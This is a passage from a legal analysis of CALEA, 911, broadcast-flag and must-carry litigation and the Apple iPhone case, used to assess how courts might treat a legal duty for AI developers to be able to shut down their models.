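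Tatel upheld this interim arrangement but rejected the FCC's apparent assumption that the J-Standard expanded the power of police to obtain the contents of communications, calling it "simply mistaken". Every capability in CALEA depends on a court order or other lawful authority, and neither the FCC nor the industry can relax the rules for getting that authority. Carriers therefore had to be able to deliver whole packets, but did not have to deliver them to an officer whose order covered only addresses.

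This is the clearest judicial support in the case for separating a duty to build a capability from an order to use it. A government could defend an AI shutdown duty by arguing that the duty authorises no shutdown, but it could not then cite the duty as its authority for shutting anything down.

### The same four features return

In September 2001 the FCC (2001) suspended the deadline for the punch list while it reconsidered. In April 2002 it reinstated all four features, this time explaining why, and gave carriers until 30 June 2002 to provide them.

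The FCC first explained that the J-Standard's definitions confused the origin of a call, which is a person or place, with the telephone number that identifies it. The industry's own diagrams showed that when a suspect puts a caller on hold, the caller's connection ends at a switch, which is not a party to the call and has no telephone number. The FCC therefore redefined all four terms as parties or places, so that a busy tone could count as information about where a call had ended.

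The FCC then interpreted "cost-effective" as cheaper than another way of doing the same job, and found no acceptable alternative for any of the four features. It also noted that the FBI had agreed to pay for the software on more than 90 per cent of switches, and that five manufacturers had already put the whole package into a single upgrade. Even if carriers passed on the full $277 million, the one-time charge would average about $1.45 for a mobile subscriber and $1.20 for a household with a landline. It declined to decide whether the features were worth their cost because it believed Congress had already made that judgement.

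For dialled digits, AT&T proposed that police buy their own decoding equipment, which the FBI reportedly thought could cost up to $20 million a year. The FCC rejected this because police would then have to receive the entire call to pick out the tones. Instead, it required carriers to be able to turn dialled-digit extraction on and off separately. Courts would decide in each case whether a pen register order was enough, and a carrier that doubted an order's validity could decline to supply the digits. Commissioner Michael Copps supported the decision but remained worried about privacy and costs for rural customers. He would have preferred a technology that separated telephone numbers from everything else, but none existed.

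The challengers won the lawsuit but eliminated none of the features. They gained nine months beyond the original September 2001 deadline, an off switch for the most intrusive feature, and a clear statement that whether that feature was legal remained undecided. The FCC (2006) later carried all six punch-list features into a new rule, which still included them in 2021.

An AI developer could expect a similar dispute over what a duty to be able to "shut down" a model requires. It might mean refusing new requests, halting automated tasks already under way, or disabling copies on rented machines in other countries, and each would require different engineering. If Congress left the choice to an agency, the agency would have to justify each requirement it added, as the FCC did. How closely a court could check those reasons would depend partly on the statute. Congress had told the FCC to consider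 cost, household bills and privacy, and the judges required it to address those factors. If a shutdown law listed no such factors, a developer challenging a requirement would have to rely mostly on the general rule that agencies must give reasons. The FCC satisfied that rule on its second attempt and kept every feature.

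## The extension to broadband and internet calls, upheld in 2006

By 2004 many Americans had replaced dial-up internet with broadband, and some had replaced ordinary telephone service with internet calls, known as voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP). In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered both services. The FCC agreed in 2005, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its order by two votes to one in June 2006. This case concerned which companies CALEA covers, so it bears more directly on whether the law could ever reach an AI developer than the first lawsuit, which concerned the features carriers must build.

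### How the FCC brought the internet within the Act

The agencies faced an obstacle because CALEA exempts information services, and the House committee had given internet service providers as an example. As the challengers later pointed out in the American Council on Education's *Brief for Petitioners* (2006), FBI director Louis Freeh had told a senator in 1994 that the bill deliberately left out the internet. The FCC itself had ruled a few years earlier that a company was not covered by CALEA merely because it used its own lines to deliver an information service.

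The agencies relied on a clause that the FCC had never used, the substantial replacement provision. It allows the FCC to treat a company as a telecommunications carrier under CALEA even if the company is not one under ordinary telephone law. In the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the agency found that both services met the clause's three conditions:

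1. The company must provide switching or transmission. Some commenters objected that "switching" in 1994 meant the work of a telephone exchange, which holds a circuit open for each call. The FCC included routers, which direct packets of data, because otherwise the clause could never reach newer technology.
2. The service must replace a substantial portion of local telephone service. The challengers thought this meant winning a large share of the local market. The FCC looked at functions instead. In 1994 a telephone line did two jobs: it carried local calls, and it connected customers to other services, including dial-up internet. VoIP replaced the first function and broadband replaced the second.
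3. Coverage must be in the public interest. The House committee had listed competition, new technology and public safety as factors. The FCC reasoned that covering every provider would favour none of them, that broadband networks had kept growing while it considered the rule, and that criminals should not escape surveillance by giving up dial-up.

The exemption for information services was still an obstacle. But CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", and the FCC took "insofar as" to mean that one part of a service could be exempt and another not. It therefore treated broadband as a hybrid. When a customer sends an email, the provider carries the packets from her house to the internet, and CALEA applies to that transmission. If the provider also stores her incoming mail, hosts her web page or looks up the numerical address of a site she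 wants to visit, CALEA doesn't apply to those functions. The House committee's report gave this reading some support, since it placed the transmission of an email inside the law and its storage outside, and divided voicemail in the same way.

The FCC's rulings under the Communications Act, the main federal law on telephone and broadcasting companies, were harder to reconcile with its CALEA order. That Act defines an information service in almost the same words as CALEA. In 2002 the FCC had ruled under the Act that cable broadband was a single, integrated information service, which freed it from most telephone regulation. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2005. On 5 August 2005 the FCC reached the same conclusion about broadband over telephone lines. Its CALEA order, adopted the same day, found that the transmission and information parts of broadband could be separated for CALEA's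 purposes.

The FCC answered that the two statutes are structured differently. It read the Communications Act as sorting a whole service into one of two categories, while CALEA contains the words "insofar as" and a replacement clause with no counterpart in the Communications Act. The FCC argued that the replacement clause would have little effect if every information service under the Communications Act were automatically exempt from CALEA.

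All the commissioners voted for the order, but two were uneasy about it. Kathleen Abernathy considered it "not without legal risk", and Michael Copps called the statute "undeniably stretched", according to InternetNews' *FCC Rings New Round of Regulatory Uncertainty*. In *Separate Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Concurring*, issued when the FCC first proposed the rule in 2004, Copps had already warned that there were better ways to ensure judicial approval.

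### What the order covered, and on what evidence

The order covers broadband providers that own or run lines or other facilities. A café that buys a connection for its customers is not covered, but the company that sells it the connection is.

For internet calls, the FCC first considered distinguishing "managed" from "non-managed" services, then dropped the idea as unworkable. It settled on covering "interconnected" VoIP, meaning services that allow live two-way conversation, need a broadband connection, need compatible equipment at the customer's end, and let users both receive calls from and make calls to the public telephone network. Providers of these services must be able to intercept all their customers' calls, including those that don't pass through the telephone network. The FCC also asked for comments on covering VoIP services that don't connect to the telephone network, but did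 not adopt such a rule.

The FCC gave providers 18 months to comply, although it had not yet decided what CALEA's four capabilities meant for broadband. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) kept the resulting deadline of 14 May 2007 and left the technical standards to industry unless someone filed a petition claiming they were deficient. It also required providers to report on their progress and to meet the FCC's security rules within 90 days.

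The government had little evidence that providers were frustrating wiretaps, though its petition had asserted that surveillance was already suffering. The American Council on Education's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* responded that the government had not identified one case in which a broadband or VoIP provider failed to comply promptly with an order. Federal court statistics showed only 12 surveillance orders involving computers in 2003 and 12 in 2004. In the one example from a law enforcement agency, Time Warner Cable had cooperated with the New York State Police, and investigators seized four kilos of cocaine and arrested eight people. Before Congress passed CALEA, by contrast, the FBI had collected 183 reports of frustrated taps.

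Congress can require an AI off switch because it expects a danger, even if no failures have been recorded, but an agency that extends an existing law to new companies normally has to support its findings with evidence. The D.C. Circuit did not discuss the objection about evidence, so its decision gives little guidance on how much would be enough.

### Three arguments, all about the statute

The challengers included associations of universities and libraries, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and a trade group for smaller telephone companies. Verizon sided with the FCC. As a telephone company already subject to CALEA, it may have wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

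The challengers mainly argued that broadband is an information service and therefore wholly exempt. CALEA defines an information service as a capability for handling information "via telecommunications", so they said the connection was part of the exempt service and the FCC could not regulate it separately. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Sentelle (2006) found this argument superficially attractive but rejected it. He agreed with the FCC that CALEA defines a carrier more broadly than the Communications Act does, and that the phrase "insofar as" suggests the two categories can overlap. CALEA is also a law enforcement statute, while Congress wrote the Communications Act to regulate commerce. The Supreme Court's decision on cable broadband did not control the case because it had only upheld a reasonable reading of a different law.

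The court upheld the extension because of *Chevron* deference, which required it to ask only whether the FCC's explanation of its reading of CALEA was reasonable. In 2000 the FCC had lost on the punch list because it had not explained its reading, but this time it had. Sentelle wrote that the judges could not discard a reasonable reading for "an alternatively plausible (or an even better) one". He also quoted an earlier opinion in which the court had upheld an agency's reading while calling it "a bit of a stretch". The majority therefore never held that the FCC's reading was the best one.

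The second argument, on VoIP, was much narrower. At the hearing, the challengers' lawyer explained that they disputed only the FCC's refusal to choose a category for VoIP, not which category it should choose. Sentelle answered that the FCC had chosen one by treating VoIP providers as carriers.

The third argument concerned private networks, which CALEA also exempts. The FCC had accepted that a university's internal network was exempt, but in a footnote it applied CALEA to companies whose facilities "support" the connection between such a network and the internet. Universities feared that this word would bring whole campus networks under CALEA. Park, writing in a law journal, reports a cost estimate of $7 billion, which the American Council on Education expected students to pay through higher tuition. Sentelle considered the fear premature because the order expressly excluded private networks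 and the universities could sue if the FCC ever tried to include them.

An AI law that applied only to models offered to outside customers would have a similar borderline case. A developer might run a powerful model only for its own staff but give it internet access. Lawmakers would need to decide whether that access should bring the model under the law even though it has no outside customers.

### The dissent

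Judge Harry Edwards said that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". He reasoned that an exempt information service includes a telecommunications component by definition, because the provider offers it via telecommunications. If the FCC can always remove that component and regulate it, nothing remains that fits the definition, and the exemption becomes "an empty set". He used the FCC's own example of stored email. Once email storage is separated from the system that delivers the messages, it is no longer offered via telecommunications, so it loses the exemption that was supposed to protect it.

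Edwards also objected to the FCC's emphasis on the need to keep surveillance law up to date with technology, which he saw as an attempt to amend the statute. He compared it to calling cinemas radio broadcasters in order to control what they show. Among other cases, he cited a 2005 decision that struck down the FCC's "broadcast flag" rule for television equipment. He concluded that the FCC should ask Congress for a new law if it wanted more power.

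The empty-set argument goes too far, because the FCC's reading left some companies wholly exempt. A web-hosting company with no lines of its own, for example, still offers its service via telecommunications, since customers reach it over someone else's connection. Edwards's argument was stronger for internet providers themselves. The House committee had named them as exempt, yet the order made those with their own networks build for interception. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, agreed with Edwards, calling the ruling contrary to what Congress had intended because it applied a law about the old telephone system to the modern internet (Yost 2006). Courts give little weight to what a sponsor says twelve years later, but Freeh's testimony supported the same view and came before the vote.

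Edwards agreed with the result on VoIP. He had no doubt that internet calling replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, and the FCC had never classified it as an information service. All three judges therefore accepted that the replacement clause could cover at least one new technology.

### Why nobody argued free speech

Neither opinion mentions freedom of speech, and the challengers do not appear to have raised it in court. One petition for review, quoted by Park, argued that the FCC had exceeded its statutory authority and acted arbitrarily, without substantial evidence and contrary to law. The American Council on Education and its allies listed four issues in their opening brief: the information-service exemption, the replacement clause, private networks, and arbitrary decision-making. They did not cite the First Amendment or any free-speech case as authority in that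 brief or their reply. After the ruling, EFF and several other challengers asked the full court to rehear the case, again arguing that the FCC had overridden CALEA's wording. The universities, which had won some reassurance about private networks, did not join the request.

Some of the same people talked about speech elsewhere. EFF lawyer Kurt Opsahl said in a statement quoted in InternetNews' *FCC CALEA Order Challenges Continue* that the order endangered the internet as "a forum for free and open expression". The FCC also received thousands of pages of comments, and someone may have made the point there. But civil liberties groups emphasized other objections in their comments. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FCC in 2004 that only Congress could extend CALEA, particularly because of the privacy risks. The first objection in the ACLU's *Comments to the FCC Urging Halt to Internet Surveillance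 Under CALEA* was that the FBI had misapplied the statutory language.

The challengers had good reasons to prefer the statutory argument. The FCC had contradicted itself on a single day, two commissioners had admitted doubts, and one of the three judges eventually agreed with them. Courts also generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on statutory grounds, and a win on the statute would have cancelled the rule for every provider.

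A speech claim would have been weaker. A duty to permit interception doesn't block any message and applies regardless of content, so a court would probably have applied intermediate scrutiny at most. The most likely complaint was that people would speak less freely on a network built for tapping. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court had held that people could not challenge Army surveillance of civilians by claiming only that its existence discouraged them from speaking.

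If Congress itself clearly imposed a shutdown duty, an AI developer could not use the best argument available in 2006, that an agency had exceeded the statute, and would have to rely more on the Constitution. A shutdown also stops a model's output, whereas a wiretap lets the conversation continue. The absence of a speech claim in the 2006 case is therefore poor evidence that such a claim would fail against an AI law. Under *Webster v. Fall*, the decision is also not a precedent on that question.

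### After the end of Chevron deference

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it consistently, but they no longer have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

The 2006 ruling still stands after *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule them. The FCC's 2005 order therefore remains lawful in the D.C. Circuit, and the agency has continued to apply it. National Law Review cites the same reading in its account of a later FCC ruling on carrier network security. An appeals court in another circuit could still decide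 the question for itself.

The FCC would have a harder case if the question were new. Its reading came eleven years after CALEA and departed from its own earlier ruling, so a court would give it little weight for age or consistency. Sentelle's remark about "an even better" reading also suggests that the majority might not have chosen the FCC's version on its own. In January 2025 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, applied *Loper Bright* to the Communications Act and held that broadband providers offer only an information service. That decision would help a challenger, although it does not interpret CALEA, and the words "insofar as" in CALEA could still lead to a different answer.

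The FCC would keep some discretion under the replacement clause, because Congress expressly left certain findings to it. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court accepted that a statute can delegate choices to an agency, with judges enforcing the limits. A court might therefore still respect the FCC's judgement that a service replaces telephone service or that coverage serves the public interest. But judges would decide for themselves whether the service falls within the exemption for information services, because that is a question about the meaning of the statute.

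If the drafters of an AI law want an agency to extend a shutdown duty to new kinds of AI systems, they should grant that power explicitly and state its limits, because an agency can no longer rely on judges to accept its reasonable interpretation of an old definition.

### Later proposals for online services

Much communication soon moved to services that CALEA did not cover, such as webmail, social networks and messaging apps. The FBI called the resulting loss of access "going dark". From 2010 the Obama administration considered legislation requiring online communications services to be able to carry out wiretap orders, and a later version would have fined companies that failed to comply. It never sent Congress a bill, and in 2015 it decided not to seek one for the time being. In 2020 three Republican senators proposed requiring device makers and online services to be able to decrypt data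 for police, but Congress did not pass their bill.

These failures weaken the claim that Americans have long accepted build duties on software companies. Even the 2005 order extended CALEA only to businesses that carried messages by newer means. The failures don't show that a build duty on software companies would be unconstitutional, since bills fail for many reasons.

### Would an AI service be exempt?

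A hosted AI model generates and processes information via telecommunications, so it closely fits CALEA's definition of an information service. The House committee also wanted the definition to allow for advances in software, as the challengers pointed out to the court in 2006. An ordinary AI service is therefore very probably exempt.

The FCC's hybrid theory doesn't change this. A customer's broadband provider carries the questions to the model and the answers back, and CALEA already applies to that transmission. Police with a wiretap order could have the provider copy a suspect's exchanges with a chatbot, although encryption would usually make them unreadable. The developer receives and answers messages but does not carry them between other people. A chatbot also does not replace the two functions of a telephone line that the FCC identified.

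Voice products are a closer case. If a developer sells an AI assistant that also lets customers make and receive ordinary telephone calls over broadband, the calling feature could meet the FCC's four-part test for interconnected VoIP, even if the developer rents the lines from someone else. The developer would then have to make the calls interceptable, while the model that drafts messages or answers questions would stay exempt. It is less clear whether the test covers an assistant that calls a restaurant without the customer on the line, because the FCC wrote the test for services that people use to talk to each other.

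CALEA does not require the companies it covers to be able to shut down a service. The four capabilities it requires all concern intercepting communications and delivering them to the government. Even the broadest reading of CALEA could give police only a way to listen to an AI system, and a way to shut it down would require a new statute.

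## Emergency calls, the broadcast flag and must-carry: three other duties on media companies

CALEA is one of several American laws and rules that dictate how private companies build or use communications equipment. Three others reached the federal courts between 1994 and 2006, but only the one on cable television produced a ruling on freedom of speech. That ruling is therefore a better guide than either CALEA lawsuit to how a court might review an AI shutdown duty under the First Amendment, although it concerned a duty to carry television stations rather than to be able to stop something.

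| Duty | Who imposed it | What the court had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-call providers must connect emergency calls | FCC, 2005 | Whether the FCC had good reasons for a 120-day deadline | Upheld, 2006 |
| Television receivers must obey a copy-control signal | FCC, 2003 | Whether Congress had given the FCC the power | Struck down, 2005 |
| Cable systems must carry local broadcast stations | Congress, 1992 | Whether the duty violated the freedom of speech | Upheld, 1997 |

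### Emergency calls

When an American dials 911 on a landline, the telephone network uses the line's fixed location to route the call to the local emergency centre. With early internet-call services, a customer in Washington could pick an area code from the other side of the country, and the routers that direct 911 calls did not recognise it. The customer could also call from any broadband connection, so the provider had no easy way to tell where the call came from. Some providers sent emergency calls to administrative lines that were not staffed for emergencies, and some callers could not get help.

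In June 2005 the FCC ordered every interconnected VoIP provider to deliver all 911 calls to the right emergency centre, along with a call-back number and the customer's registered address. It accepted the registered address because providers could not yet detect where a travelling customer was. Providers could connect to the emergency network themselves, hire someone else to do it, or find another solution, but they had only until 28 November 2005, 120 days after the order took effect. Neither the FCC nor the courts suspended the duty during the lawsuit that followed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DC Circuit Affirms FCC's VoIP E911 Rules* (2006).

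Five providers brought that lawsuit, *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2006. They accepted that some kind of 911 rule was necessary and mainly objected to the deadline. None of their three arguments concerned freedom of speech. The court therefore applied the ordinary test of an agency's reasoning, whether the FCC had acted arbitrarily or capriciously, and all three judges ruled for the FCC.

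The providers said that nobody had shown how to meet the deadline for customers who travel or use distant area codes. But Intrado was already selling a service that did this, and Vonage, the largest internet-call provider, had agreed to use it throughout Verizon's 28-state territory before the deadline. The FCC also relied on a successful trial in Rhode Island. The providers objected that Rhode Island has only one emergency centre, so the trial could not show whether calls would reach the right one. Judge Griffith, who wrote the opinion, conceded that the trial differed from what the order demanded but deferred to the FCC's prediction. The National Emergency Number Association had estimated that providers could reach most of the national system in 120 days and the rest four to six months later. Griffith thought that was sufficient, given that the FCC had weighed the drawbacks of haste against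 the lives at stake.

An AI developer who argued that a fast shutdown was technically impossible would face the same difficulty if a competitor could already do it. The FCC had also told internet-call providers exactly what information to deliver and where, whereas carriers under CALEA began their four-year compliance period without an agreed specification.

The providers also complained that the order made them use an emergency network owned mostly by the established telephone companies, without requiring those companies to give them access. The D.C. Circuit accepted this arrangement because the major telephone companies were already cooperating. An AI developer that rents its machines may likewise depend on the data centre's owner to cut the power or disable a copy of the model. If lawmakers place the whole duty on the developer, they will need either some evidence that the owners will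 cooperate or a matching duty on the owners.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, joined the opinion but went further. He argued that the FCC could have banned providers from selling voice service until they could connect emergency calls, so it could also take the lesser step of banning sales after 120 days, whether or not that deadline was feasible. The other two judges declined to consider this argument because the FCC had not relied on it. The FCC's lawyer had told the court at the hearing that the deadline would not stand if providers could not meet it.

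Kavanaugh's position is the opposite of CALEA's rule, which excuses carriers that cannot reasonably comply. A strict AI law would follow Kavanaugh and keep a model off the market until its developer could shut it down. But he was interpreting the FCC's powers under several public-safety statutes, and he did not discuss freedom of speech. In a case involving a speech claim, the government could not assume that it had the greater power to ban offering the model, because that ban would also need to survive First Amendment review.

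### The broadcast flag

In the early 2000s, film studios and broadcasters worried that viewers would copy digital television programmes and spread them over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC adopted the broadcast flag, a piece of code that a station could embed in its signal. Any device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including a computer, had to detect the flag and block redistribution of the programme. The FCC admitted that mass copying was "not imminent" but wanted to act before it began.

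The broadcast flag rule is closer to a shutdown duty than CALEA or the 911 order is, because it required manufacturers to build in a function that would stop the equipment from doing something in response to a signal. Unlike a shutdown duty, it put the function in equipment that customers owned, and no one at the manufacturer decided whether to obey the signal.

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers sued the FCC, arguing that it lacked the power to adopt the rule, that the rule conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not reasoned properly. In May 2005 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the first argument and did not rule on the others. Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented in the broadband case a year later, wrote the decision, which FindLaw reproduces as *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

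The FCC had cited no statute about copying or receiver design. It relied on its ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules that support its other duties. The FCC has that power only if the subject falls within its general authority over communication by wire and radio and the rule reasonably serves a responsibility that Congress has given it. The flag failed the first condition because it had no effect until the broadcast was over. By then, Edwards reasoned, the television was no longer receiving a communication, and the FCC had never in its seventy years claimed authority over receivers at that stage.

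Later statutes supported his reading. In 1962 Congress authorised the FCC to require that television sets be able to receive every broadcast channel, which is itself a capability mandate. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed broader language that would have let the FCC set performance standards for receivers. When the FCC later used the law to demand better reception than existing technology could provide, the D.C. Circuit struck that down too. In 1982 Congress passed another law letting the FCC set standards for protecting home electronics from radio interference. Neither grant would have been necessary if the FCC already had general power over receiver design.

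The end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken this decision, because Edwards refused to defer to the FCC. He held that an agency must first show that Congress has given it authority over the subject. A federal agency that tried to create an AI shutdown duty from its general powers would face the same objection. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the duty into a statute, and it considered legislating for the flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* describes a 2006 proposal, included in two bills, that would have expressly authorised the FCC to adopt a broadcast flag, but neither bill became law.

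The libraries did have an interest in communicating. North Carolina State University's library was helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a language course, and the flag would probably have prevented that. Edwards cited this example to explain why the libraries could sue before the rule took effect. Two FCC commissioners had dissented in part because stations could put the flag on public-domain material, and one also objected to its use on news. But the libraries' listed claims did not include freedom of speech, so nobody knows how a court would have ruled on the flag under the First Amendment.

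Users of an AI system would find it harder to sue so early, because a shutdown capability would not affect them until someone used it.

### Why cable operators were speakers

The third duty, known as must-carry, came from Congress, so the companies could not argue that an agency had exceeded its powers. By 1992 at least 60 per cent of American households had cable television, and only about one community in a hundred had more than one cable system. Congress feared that cable operators would drop local broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising, and that the stations would then decline or close. That would hurt the 40 per cent of households that relied on free television through an aerial. The Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992 therefore required cable operators to carry local stations. Systems with more than twelve channels had to set aside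 up to a third of their capacity for them.

Cable operators and the companies that make cable channels, including Turner Broadcasting, sued under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treated an operator's choice of channels as speech, much like a newspaper's choice of which articles to print, even though operators mostly transmit programmes that other people have made. A telephone company makes no such choice, because it connects whichever calls its customers make. Must-carry interfered with speech because it left operators in control of fewer channels and made cable programmers compete for those that remained.

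At the first Supreme Court hearing in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the challengers' lawyer argued that the law went much further than stopping unfair competition. According to the transcript, he said it applied to every decision not to carry a local station, whatever the operator's reason, and so completely overrode the operator's editorial discretion.

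The government hoped courts would apply to cable the lenient standard they apply to broadcasters, who use a limited supply of radio frequencies. In 1994 the justices unanimously refused, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission (1994, 1997)*. A hosted AI model does not use scarce frequencies either, so the government would be unlikely to get that standard for a shutdown duty.

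### Why the duty was content-neutral

Once the operators counted as speakers, the case depended heavily on whether must-carry was content-based. In 1994 a majority of the justices decided that it was not. An operator's burden depended on how many channels it had, not on what it showed, and a local station could claim a place whatever its programmes or opinions. Congress also wanted to keep free television available to people without cable, a purpose that did not depend on anyone's message.

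Must-carry favoured broadcasters over cable programmers. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because the two groups' signals reached viewers in different ways, and because only broadcasters risked losing their place on cable to a company that controlled the connection. The Court repeated in 1997 that a cable operator could silence competing speakers "with a mere flick of the switch". This reasoning would help a government defend an AI law that covers only the largest developers, provided that it chose them by a technical measure such as computing power and for reasons of safety. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Congress imposed must-carry to stop a private company from switching other speakers off, whereas a shutdown order would give the government that power.

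Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and three colleagues disagreed that the must-carry law was content-neutral. They noted that Congress had praised local stations for their news and educational programmes, which looked to them like a preference for certain content. In her 1997 dissent in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, O'Connor objected that the majority was ignoring one of the government's main defences of the law, that it preserved diverse, high-quality programming that served local needs. Legislators supporting an AI shutdown duty could create a similar problem by complaining about a chatbot's political bias, because challengers could quote those complaints as evidence that the duty targets content.

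### What evidence the Court demanded

Intermediate scrutiny still requires the government to justify a law, and in 1994 the government had not yet done so. Most of the justices were unwilling to strike must-carry down, but they did not have enough evidence to uphold it. They sent the case back to the trial court to establish whether local stations were in danger and how much cable programming the law displaced. The parties spent eighteen months gathering evidence, in addition to three years of congressional hearings, and produced tens of thousands of pages.

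When the case returned, Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that the government had to show only that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not that it was right. Judges defer to Congress more than they would to an agency, and Congress is "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs".

The evidence of danger was considerable. By the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 broadcast stations for at least a year, in 7,945 incidents. The ten largest cable companies had increased their share of subscribers from just under 42 per cent in 1985 to nearly 54 per cent in 1989. Many also owned stakes in channels they carried, which gave them a reason to favour those channels. One internal memo told local managers to launch an affiliated channel and, if no channel was free, to "make one free".

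The cable companies also had good evidence. While no must-carry rule was in force, only 31 broadcast stations had gone off the air, one of them because of a tornado, and 263 new ones had started. The average cable system voluntarily carried the stations that accounted for about 97 per cent of viewing in homes without cable. Kennedy replied that growth in the number of stations had slowed from 4.5 per cent in 1986 to 1.7 per cent in 1992, and that broadcasters' advertising revenue had fallen by 11 per cent in real terms between 1986 and 1991. A recession might explain part of that fall, but he let Congress choose the better explanation. The government might well have lost if he had required it to prove that must-carry was necessary.

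The evidence on the burden was more one-sided. Operators had met 87 per cent of their obligations with empty channels, and 94.5 per cent of the country's 11,628 cable systems had dropped no programming. The rest had dropped 1.22 services on average. Nationally, operators still carried 99.8 per cent of what they had carried before. The companies did not seriously dispute these numbers but said urban systems were more crowded than the averages suggested.

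The challengers also proposed milder alternatives, including subsidies for broadcasters and a switch that would let subscribers change between cable and an aerial. The trial court had found that none would work as well, and under intermediate scrutiny the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option.

This gives some support to a shutdown duty. Congress could act on reasonable predictions about dangerous AI systems, as long as it collected substantial evidence for them. And if judges measure the burden by how much speech a law displaces, a shutdown duty would be much easier to defend than a shutdown order.

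### How must-carry survived by one vote

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld must-carry in March 1997 by five votes to four. The government had said the law's purposes were to preserve free local television, give the public many sources of information, and promote fair competition. Kennedy and three other justices accepted all three purposes. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast the fifth vote, did not rely on the competition argument. He accepted that the law placed a real burden on speech but thought that keeping a rich mix of programmes available to people without cable justified that burden.

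O'Connor, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. They rejected the claim of neutrality and wanted much more detailed evidence, such as which of the dropped stations still qualified for carriage and what the bankrupt stations' markets had been like. Kennedy considered this demand for evidence an improper burden on Congress. A court that shared the dissenters' view of evidence would scrutinize an AI law based mainly on predictions much more strictly.

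Both *Turner* rulings still stand. The cable company Cablevision later asked the Supreme Court to overrule them, and the Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. The Court declined to take the case, and in 2025 it relied on both rulings in *Paxton*.

### Selecting speech and adding functions

Must-carry forced cable operators to show stations they might have rejected. The 911 order and the broadcast flag instead required companies to add a function to a product, which is probably the main reason speech was not part of the disputes over them. An internet-call provider does not choose what its customers say to an ambulance dispatcher, and a television manufacturer does not choose what its customers watch.

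Building an off switch likewise adds a function. The developer can still decide how the model answers, which subjects it refuses to discuss and what tone it takes. Those decisions are more like a cable operator's selection of channels than the switch is. In 2024 the Supreme Court extended the idea of editorial choice to social media. It treated a platform's choices about which views to convey as expressive, but suggested that different parts of one service might need different treatment. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Facebook's curated feed might be an expressive product while its direct messages might not be. A court could similarly treat a law about a chatbot's answers as a regulation of speech, and a law about the power supply to its servers as something else.

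Exemptions could undo this advantage. Virginia limited the time that minors could spend on social media but exempted services consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. A trial court held that these exemptions favoured some subjects over others and applied strict scrutiny. An AI law that covered every powerful model except those used for journalism or entertainment would also risk strict scrutiny, even if it required only an off switch.

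### Incidental burdens after Paxton

A duty to add a function can still burden speech, as the age check in *Paxton* did for adult visitors to the Texas websites. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filtering software on their children's devices. The appeals court applied the most lenient test, asking only whether the law had a rational basis.

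The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. It rejected strict scrutiny because the First Amendment does not protect minors' access to material that is obscene for them, and adults, who may see it, have no right to avoid proving their age. It also rejected rational-basis review, which would let legislatures disguise attempts to suppress speech behind respectable purposes. The Texas law survived even though filtering software might have been less restrictive. It helped Texas that many pornographic websites already used the verification methods the law required.

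Justice Elena Kagan saw no need for a new category. She argued that the law impeded adults' access to speech that is protected for them, and did so because of the speech's content, which settled the matter (Howe 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). The majority's test was less strict than the one the Court had used for a federal law in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that this may signal a wider shift in the Court's speech cases.

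*Paxton* helps the government most if an AI law is aimed at something the First Amendment does not protect, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers. Any loss to the model's lawful users could then count as incidental, even though the model communicates in words. But a shutdown would restrict those users more than the Texas law restricts adults, who can still visit the website after proving their age. If the developer could have stopped the break-in by disabling one customer's account or the model's internet access, a complete shutdown might burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that requires developers to be able to restrict a model in stages would therefore be easier to defend than one that provides only for shutting it down.

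## Apple's refusal in 2016 and the claim that compelled code is compelled speech

In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software for unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, and Apple argued in court that the government was forcing engineers to speak. Nobody who challenged CALEA, the 911 deadline or the broadcast flag had made that argument in court. An AI developer could make it against a duty to build an off switch, but Apple's case ended before any judge ruled on the argument.

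### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone used by one of them, Syed Farook. The FBI had a search warrant, and the county, which employed Farook and owned the phone, agreed to the search. But nobody knew the passcode, and the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to remove the erase function and the limit on guesses, with custom software if necessary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The FBI could then try passcodes until it found the right one.

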